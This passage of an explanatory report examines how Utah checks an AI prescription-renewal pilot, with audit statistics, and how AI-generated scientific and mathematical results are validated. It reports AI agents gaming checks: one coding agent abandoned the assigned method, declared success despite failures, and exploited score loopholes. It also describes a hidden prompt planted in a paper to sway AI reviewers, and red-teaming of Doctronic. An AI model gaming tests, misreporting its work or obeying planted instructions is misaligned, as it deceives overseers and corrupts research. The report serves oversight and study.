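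The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had wanted more information for just 5% of them, they would have questioned about 33 more.

Agreement with these physicians is also weak evidence that the AI is safe. They work for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could easily agree on the wrong answer. Surescripts would not reveal the problem, because it holds no laboratory results. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each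 other. This comparison is a fair test of the AI's judgement, but it can't detect errors caused by information missing from the record they all used. If the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate.

High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would simply have renewed the prescription, the first reviewers would have approved about 742 of the 1,000 requests immediately. A program that approved everything would have matched their decisions 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI matched them in about 848 cases, or 85%, which is a real improvement but smaller than a reader might infer from the 91% or 97% figures.

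None of these figures measures what happened to patients. According to a status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months of operation. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, using a published scale. But a physician approved every renewal, so the absence of incidents reflects the AI and the physicians working together. The best evidence about the AI alone is the 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither physician would have approved without more information. Without review, all 22 would have gone to a pharmacy. Many would probably have done no harm, but nobody can tell that from an agreement rate.

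### What a clean record can establish

Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find no serious error. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

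*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 250 renewals without a serious error, the serious-error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,250 it could still be as high as 0.24%. Fortune reports that one of Doctronic's founders thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At a rate of 0.24%, there would be about 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,250 renewals are too few to establish that.

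The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the bound becomes 5/*n*, which is 2% after 250 renewals and 0.4% after 1,250.

The original plan spread its first 250 patients over 192 drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug. Many would have been taking common medicines such as statins, so physicians might have reviewed no renewals at all of the rarer drugs before phase two. The amended contract is a clear improvement. If its groups are the nine classes in the drug list, phase one will cover 2,250 renewals, or 250 for each class. The class of drugs that prevent clots has five members, so each would get 50 reviews on average. But the cardiovascular class has about 40, so each would get only about six.

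No pilot could test every drug separately. Lowering the bound to one serious error in 1,000 takes 3,000 renewals without a serious error, so testing 190 drugs separately would take 570,000. Pooling results across drugs makes sense for errors that have little to do with the drug, such as misreading a label, but it is much less convincing for an error such as renewing apixaban without noticing that the patient's kidneys are failing.

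For dangers doctors already know about, a fixed rule works better than waiting for errors. In its May memo, the state proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. If the patient answered "yes" to any question, the AI would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, the patient would see a physician after about 90 days, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. A rule like this could have protected the dabigatran patient in the clinic with 200 prescriptions a day. The state has also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the program.

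### What a monthly sample can miss

In phase three, nobody would check most renewals. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is five patients. A 10% audit covers 100 renewals, and the chance that it includes at least one of the five errors is about

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%

With a 5% audit, which covers 50 renewals a month, the auditors would have about a 22% chance of finding an error in a given month, so in most months they would find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they would need to sample about 600 renewals, which takes six months at 100 a month or a year at 50. In that time, between 30 and 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal. If the auditors recognise only 60% of the errors in front of them, the monthly chance of finding one with a sample of 100 drops from 39% to 26%.

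An audit of this size can still catch an AI that goes badly wrong. If 5% of renewals were wrong, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one error. But the audit is poor at detecting a gradual decline. If the error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the auditors would go from finding about one error every two months to one a month, an increase that could easily be chance.

An audit's ability to detect errors depends more on the number of cases reviewed than on the percentage. If the AI made errors in 0.5% of renewals, a 10% audit of 10,000 renewals a month would cover 1,000 cases and have less than a 1% chance of finding no errors. Utah could require a minimum number of reviews each month, which would matter most while the service is small. It could also direct more reviews to blood thinners, older patients and drugs that the AI has recently begun to renew.

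Simulated patients could help with rare combinations. Testers could send the AI hundreds of invented requests from people with failing kidneys or a dangerous new prescription, without putting anyone at risk. An outside team has already tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave and found potential weaknesses, though the state judged that its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### The licensing board's demand

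On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and they argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. They warned that without this, patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

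State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a physician was reviewing every renewal, medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the results.

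The officials had a good answer for phase one, since a physician was reviewing patients' renewals, but the board's main concern applies to phases two and three. The board described how doctors should handle refills, but in its memo two weeks later, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that covering clinicians often approve them from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

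The office acknowledged that these comparisons have limits, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose can change as a patient's kidney function or blood pressure changes. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a video appointment. It instead recommended encouraging either step and recording why patients decline.

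Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two other objections in a commentary that TechTarget summarises. One is that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. The office's review supported this objection. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now requires companies in the sandbox to insure themselves against malpractice claims or set aside money for them.

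The accountability of the physician named on each prescription remains somewhat ambiguous. In its answers to common questions, the state describes that physician as responsible and the licensing standards as "untouched". But in the signed contract, the licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI. In later phases, this protection may cover a physician who never saw the case, though an injured patient can still sue.

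Mello also worries about "scope creep", in which a company gradually changes or extends a system after regulators have accepted it. Doctronic's founders already hope to add injectable drugs and new prescriptions for low-risk conditions. They have also said they can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily. Tuning could help the 87 patients per 1,000 in that group, but if the system also began approving requests from 5% of the 193 who rightly went to a physician, about ten people would lose a review they needed. Results from before the change would not show whether this had happened.

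### What patients gain from less checking

Supporters of the pilot reject premise 5 for routine renewals. They argue that requiring a clinician's time for each one does more harm than good because clinicians are scarce. The state memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The shortage may get worse. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Doctronic charges $4, and its founders say the chatbot almost always gets a prescription to the pharmacy within 30 minutes.

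Running out of medicine can be dangerous. The memo cites research linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Faster refills would prevent only some of these. Fierce Healthcare reports that Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford their medicine. When the state published its status report, it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot had improved anyone's health.

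Most of this supports using the chatbot, not removing the physician. In phase one, someone without a doctor can already request a renewal at midnight, and a physician approves it. Removing the physician would save only the money and time spent on that approval. The savings could still be considerable. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on a renewal, the review costs $5, more than the patient pays for the whole service.

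Delay can also harm patients. Suppose that waiting for approval leads 1% of patients to go without their medicine, that the AI gets 0.5% of renewals wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of those errors. For every 1,000 renewals, review would prevent three errors and cause ten gaps in treatment. Review would be worthwhile only if a wrong renewal did more than about three times as much harm as a gap. For a blood thinner, the comparison is hard because a wrong renewal may cause a bleed and a gap may cause a stroke.

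The real pilot provides limited evidence of this trade-off. For every 1,000 requests, the first physicians questioned 65 renewals that the AI had recommended, and the second physicians thought 43 of those were fine. If the second physicians were right, the review delayed about two sound renewals for each one that needed more information. Doctronic could help settle the question by measuring how long each approval takes and how many patients drop out while they wait. But the contract lists time to renewal as a benchmark only for phase three, when most of that delay would already be gone.

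### Three more pilots and outside evaluators

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots and a role for outside evaluators, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The state also signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health for future tests.

August AI renews prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health's AI goes further and can start a treatment. It assesses mild to moderate acne from a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. It is not allowed to treat children, pregnant women or people with severe acne.

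The table compares the prescribing pilots. The figures come from the signed Doctronic contract, Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The last two rows apply the 3/*n* rule.

| | Doctronic (as signed) | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 refills | First 100 patients |
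| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 refills | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 5% in each drug class | At least 10% a month |
| Upper bound if the first stage is clean | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Upper bound if both stages are clean | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's stages are the shortest, although its AI has the most freedom. The short stages are defensible because the most likely side effects of its treatments are redness, dryness and peeling. A 3% rate of these reactions would be tolerable, unlike a 3% rate of serious bleeding. August AI's minimum for each drug class ensures that the audit includes less common medicines, but a class with 40 refills a month would still need only two reviews.

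Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, through a separate contract with its own limits. That is safer than letting a company extend an existing product, although the move looks like the widening that Mello feared. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Mello is also on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI.

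The state has also tightened its rules for pilots in which an AI starts a treatment. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the company must show at least 95% concordance across hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops" (fixed rules that block unsafe cases). Outside auditors will examine the decision logs and test the safeguards. Whether an AI meets the threshold can depend on how concordance is defined. Doctronic's AI would miss 95% if only the first physicians' reviews counted (91%) but pass on the combined figure (97%).

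### When to halt or step back

In the newer pilots, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then goes back to full physician review. Doctronic's signed contract lets the state end the pilot at any time but does not automatically restore full physician review after such an event. It also requires the company to report only the harm it becomes aware of. A patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal will go to an emergency department, which may have no reason to tell Doctronic.

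If the AI misses a hard stop, its renewals for the affected drug group should be halted, even if the patient is unharmed. Hard stops are supposed to work every time, so a single failure means the software is not doing what regulators approved.

The state should set a limit on errors of judgement before each stage begins, when nobody has a result to defend. If it tolerates one serious error in 1,000 renewals, an AI that just met this standard would make four or more serious errors among the 1,000 renewals reviewed in phase two only about 2% of the time. Four would therefore be a strong reason to return to reviewing renewals before they are issued, and one would be a reason to investigate.

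The system should also go back a stage, at least for the drugs concerned, after a change to a new language model, a looser rule for escalation or a longer drug list. An unexplained change in the AI's behaviour calls for the same caution. If it suddenly escalated 15% of requests instead of 28%, it might have improved, or it might be failing to identify complicated patients.

The most important evidence would come from comparing patients who renew through the AI with similar patients who renew in the usual way. The state could count how many in each group ran out of medicine, had a serious side effect or went to hospital. If the AI's patients did worse, the state should go back to full review, even if Doctronic's physicians had agreed with every renewal. If they did as well or better without a physician's approval, safety would not be a reason to bring the physician back.

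## Checking AI-run experiments and AI-written research

To judge an AI that renews prescriptions, Utah can count the patients who bleed or run out of medicine. A research finding is harder to judge because its errors may harm nobody for years. An AI's report of a new battery material starts to affect other work when researchers publish it and others rely on it. If the report is wrong, the first sign may be that a laboratory has tried for a year to make the material work and failed.

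Validating a finding means establishing that it is true, that the reported evidence supports it, that it is new, and that other people could reproduce it. A finding can meet some of these conditions and not others. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Other people had already published those solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The problems were listed as "open" on a website only because its owner didn't know of a solution.

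The amount of work to check is growing fast. An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, such as choosing a hypothesis, running experiments and writing the paper. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe one called FARS that ran for 417 hours and produced more than 166 papers, or one every two and a half hours. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, concludes that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one.

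### The ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks by strength, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion at the bottom.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Every step of a proof follows from the axioms | A theorem that differs from the intended one; a result that is already known |
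| Executable test | The code runs and reaches a certain score | A score that has little to do with the claim |
| Physical measurement | What an instrument recorded | A wrong interpretation of the recording |
| Human judgement | A specialist finds the claim sound and worthwhile | Plausible errors, and errors outside the specialist's field |
| Another model's opinion | The work resembles good work | Errors that both models tend to make |

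Executable tests are quick and easy to run, but an AI can pass one after abandoning the idea it was supposed to test. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents attempt four machine-learning projects from idea to paper. One project was meant to build a new planning method into an existing system. When training hit time limits with only 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard method. The new program would still have passed a test that only checked whether it ran. Three of the four projects failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. The study used models from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

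Simulations have a similar weakness. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents are particularly good at finding loopholes that earn a high score without meeting the real objective. The paper proposes using simulations to discard bad ideas before an experiment, but not to replace the experiment.

Human judgement is weakest when people have only an idea to assess. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and rated the model's ideas as more novel. When researchers carried out ideas of both kinds in a follow-up study, the ones that had seemed most novel fell short of their ratings.

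Having a second AI model review the work is the easiest check to run at scale, but also the easiest to fool. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a published biomechanics paper contained a hidden instruction asking AI reviewers for a favorable review. Even without tampering, a model may be a poor judge. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell ChemCrow's correct results from its flawed ones. GPT-4 is now old, but a stronger model may still share blind spots with the system it is judging, especially if the same company made both.

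The ladder ranks kinds of check, not individual checks. A good crystallographer is worth more than a measurement that software has misread.

### What 24 systems let others check

Ding and colleagues also examined what the developers of AI scientists disclose. They started with 125 candidate publications and coded the full papers on 24 systems that people can run, mostly for computing research.

| What the developers disclose | Systems | Share |
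|---|---|---|
| At least one point where a person enters | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| How they selected the reported results | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 of 24 | 38% |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of what an agent did. Without them, someone who runs the same code may get a different result and not know why. The selection policy matters because an AI can easily run many experiments and report only the best. If an agent tests 20 useless ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only that result can't tell it from a real discovery.

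The figure of 21 out of 24 is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts human involvement at any stage. Often a person supplies a topic, a template or an earlier paper to build on before the research begins, which does not validate the result.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. One person did the coding, and a second repeated part of it for ten of the systems, using only the abstracts. The two agreed 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released, but only 60% on novelty checks and 50% on how autonomous a system was. Ding and colleagues treat the less reliable figures as showing a direction rather than a precise rate. They did not test whether the released code still runs.

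Nine of the systems feed their results back into the next round of research. Seven of them choose the next step using an internal score or an automated reviewer, and the developers of another did not provide evidence that its loop works as they claim. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that predates AI agents built on language models, used physical measurements to choose its next experiment. A system that optimizes its own score can raise that score for weeks without discovering anything true about the world. Physical measurements don't prevent this if the system misinterprets them, as critics say happened at the A-Lab.

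### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, a team at Berkeley reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days, a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted. Making and characterising a new inorganic compound can take a chemist months, so this seemed a remarkable advance.

The targets came from databases of materials that computers had predicted to be stable. For each one, a model trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm suggested a better recipe. In all, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes.

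Everything depended on identifying the product correctly. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ for which

*n*λ = 2*d* sin θ

where *n* is a whole number. Measuring the reflections over a range of angles gives a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Chemists usually compare the peaks with those of known compounds, but the A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, explain that they simulated the patterns from the predicted structures instead. Machine-learning models then estimated which compounds each sample contained. To confirm the answer, software performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of an assumed structure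 until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

A close fit shows that the assumed structure could have produced the pattern, but it does not rule out other explanations. Within about two months of the announcement, chemists at Princeton and University College London had re-examined all the claimed successes, including two that the Berkeley team had made with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 43 materials was new. Some of the fits were very poor, and some patterns matched a mixture of known compounds better than they matched the target. Three of the compounds were real, but other researchers had reported them after the A-Lab's database was compiled and before its paper came out.

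The most common problem involved disorder. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own set of positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The databases of predicted materials contain only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound can look like a new material. Ordering often produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but X-rays can hardly distinguish two metals with similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in disordered form. The A-Lab had no good evidence that these compounds were ordered, which was the only feature that would have made them new.

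*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) later supported this criticism with software that searches for the disordered relatives of ordered crystals. Of 35 materials the A-Lab had reported making, 22 had a disordered relative already in the experimental literature. This evidence is only partly independent, because some of those relatives came from Leeman and colleagues' analysis.

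Leeman and colleagues also objected that the A-Lab's software looked for evidence that the target was present without also checking whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or contaminants could explain each pattern. *Dara* (2025) partly addresses this objection with an automated tool that considers several hypotheses for the same pattern. Proving that a material is new can still require a purer sample or a separate measurement of which elements it contains.

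In their 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the Berkeley team accept that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside experts reviewed the analysis. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed the word "novel" from the paper's title.

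The critics could still be right about disorder despite the correction. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, so they can count a sample as a success when Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound. The claim that made the A-Lab famous, that it had produced many materials new to science, did not hold up. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports the A-Lab's ability to run a campaign of experiments automatically and use X-ray results to guide it.

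People checked the claim twice before publication. Human scientists wrote the paper, and *Nature*'s referees approved it. Specialists in crystal structures, who had no stake in the result and could examine the data for each compound, later found the problems. The experiments had lasted 17 days, but the specialists needed about two months, and the correction took more than two years.

### When a proof checker replaces the referee

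Mathematics has a much better check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and results already proved, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. This works even if the proof came from an opaque network with a poor track record, so premises 1 and 2 of the argument for human validation no longer matter for correctness. The check can also be fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

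People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as someone coded it. If that statement accidentally includes a condition that no number can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof, because a claim about no numbers cannot be false, but the proof will have no bearing on the original problem. A reviewer must also look for placeholders that let an unproved step through. These checks are far less work than refereeing, since the statement may take a few lines and the proof hundreds of pages.

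A proof checker also can't check whether an idea is new. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from an AI model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. The proofs were correct, but Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250 pages found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

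On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

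The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on a construction from it. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if anyone had formalised it.

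The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) cover only the fatal errors OpenAI acknowledged in one day, so they don't establish the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

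For those results, human readers are still the main check, and there are not enough of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been a sensible rule, and nobody would have had to referee 722 papers to follow it. Mathematicians could then have spent their time on what the proofs mean, since they may want more than a verified proof that nobody can explain.

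### Where to put people in an AI-run laboratory

Software can't verify a chemistry experiment the way it can verify a formal proof, so laboratories have to decide where human checking is most useful. Having a person approve every step is rarely practical. The A-Lab tried a new recipe about every 70 minutes, day and night, and waiting for a chemist to approve each one would have been the slowest step.

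People have kept more control over choosing the research question than over any other part of the work. In the recent discoveries that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues review, including antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus and a possible drug for an eye disease, people chose the problem and carried out the physical experiments. Choosing the problem lets people decide the purpose of the research, but it doesn't help them catch a wrong result.

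Researchers can also require the AI to get a person's approval for any action that is not in the protocol. The protocol might list the permitted chemicals, amounts and temperatures. The AI could work within that list without asking, but it would need approval to use an unlisted solvent or switch to a different method. In Trehan and Chopra's project, such a rule would have stopped the coding agent when it replaced the new method with a standard one. The rule resembles the limits that physicians set for UpDoc's insulin doses, and it takes people little time if the protocol covers most of what the AI needs to do.

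Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, is stricter. The AI checks its protocol against a list that includes units, timings and transfers between plates, and a person reviews the protocol before the robot carries it out. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that self-checks with specific guidance improved the procedure, while open-ended ones were better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals but sometimes added unnecessary steps. This is early evidence from one laboratory and one machine, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five test experiments.

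University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* describes a program that monitors a self-driving laboratory and alerts researchers if its progress slows, so they can decide whether to change strategy. With this help, the laboratory made a polymer that performed 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from human decisions.

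Flagging saves time, but people may assume that unflagged results are sound, a form of automation bias. Pal and Mueller's tool helps researchers find papers by FARS that deserve a closer look, partly by using review scores from another AI. About 76% of the 103 papers they analysed scored between 5 and 6, so the scores alone do little to help a reader choose. AI review, the weakest of the checks, therefore helps decide which papers get a stronger one. A laboratory could reduce the risk by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged results.

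The most convincing check is to repeat the key experiments. If 4 of 40 claimed successes are wrong, repeating 10 chosen at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. But the repetition must be able to expose the error. If another laboratory had followed the A-Lab's recipes and used the same software to read the X-ray patterns, it would probably have made the same mistakes. Measuring the samples with a different technique, or giving the patterns to an independent crystallographer, would have been a better test than running the robots for another 17 days.

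### Are AI scientists unfit to work alone?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the way developers build and train today's AI systems makes them unsuitable for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences, and that better checks, better tools and more computing power would not be enough to fix this. They accept that AI is useful as a "co-scientist" and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof assistant can report an error within seconds.

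Their argument begins with the choice of problem. AI works best on measurable goals, which draws research towards them. In the search for a solid battery electrolyte, an AI can optimise how well a material conducts ions, but a person has to judge whether conductivity or ease of manufacture is more urgent. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%.

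Bisht and colleagues' next concern is the models' training data. Journals publish successes and leave out most failures, along with practical knowledge such as which reagents vary between suppliers. In a 2016 study, a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. This supports the concern about missing data, but it also suggests that laboratories can help fix the problem by recording all their failures and training AI on them.

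They also argue that training models to give answers people prefer pushes them towards consensus. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers were similar in meaning. Human scientists follow fashions too, but thousands of laboratories that use the same few models could all overlook the same idea. Finally, they object that most benchmarks test single answers, while research requires noticing a surprising measurement and changing course.

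Some results from 2026 show AI solving problems that experts had not managed to solve. International Business Times reports that OpenAI's October batch includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Bisht and colleagues could reply that they already make an exception for mathematics.

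Trehan and Chopra's one successful project is closer to what Bisht and colleagues say AI lacks, because it involved planning experiments. It tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, and found that the method fails. By Trehan and Chopra's own rating, AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, the coding and the writing. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper after a human expert and three AI reviewers had read it. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions. But only one of Trehan and Chopra's four attempts succeeded, and they list weak scientific taste in experimental design among the recurring failings. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also report that agents that approach experts' performance on closed questions complete only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks.

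Better models may improve on that record, though Bisht and colleagues doubt it. In a study they cite, the underlying model explained 41% of the variation in success and the surrounding software only 1.5%, which suggests that a much better model could make a large difference.

But the proofs and the jailbreak project were entirely digital, so neither required an AI to recognise a contaminated sample or wait months for a synthesis that might fail for reasons no paper mentions. AI may be getting better at choosing questions. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the problems in the October batch itself, because they seemed too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of, Infobae reports. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. As of July, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no case in which an AI had made a genuinely new laboratory discovery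 and confirmed it experimentally without people.

Bisht and colleagues may therefore be wrong to treat these limits as built in, but they are right that nobody has yet shown an AI overcoming all of them in a physical science. How much autonomy an AI gets should depend more on how well its results can be checked than on how well it plans. An AI that proves theorems in Lean can work unsupervised, provided that someone later reads the theorem statements. An AI that makes powders can also run unsupervised, but its claim to have made a new material should not be accepted until someone has tried to explain the same measurements with a known one.

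## Whether science needs human understanding when AI is more accurate

Every check on an AI-run laboratory exists because the AI might be wrong. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask whether people would still have a reason to do science if AI were never wrong. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein nobody has imaged. People may be unable to find the explanations themselves.

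Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the oracle's answers. But in a world that relied on the oracle, nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or carry on the research if the oracle stopped. Someone would also have to choose what to ask and decide what the answers meant for people.

The rest of their argument uses a weaker assumption, that AI does the main work of science faster, more accurately and with less bias than people do. Such an AI could still make mistakes and might not share human values.

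### Durable, collective human understanding

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values. A person can gain knowledge by taking someone's word for it, but to understand something, they must grasp the explanation themselves. Understanding is collective if it is spread across a community whose members can check one another, so no single scientist has to grasp everything. It is durable if each generation passes on the ability to understand as well as the results.

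They divide understanding into three abilities:

- comprehension, which is being able to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limitations;
- critical assessment, which is being able to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary;
- capability retention, which is being able to go on doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

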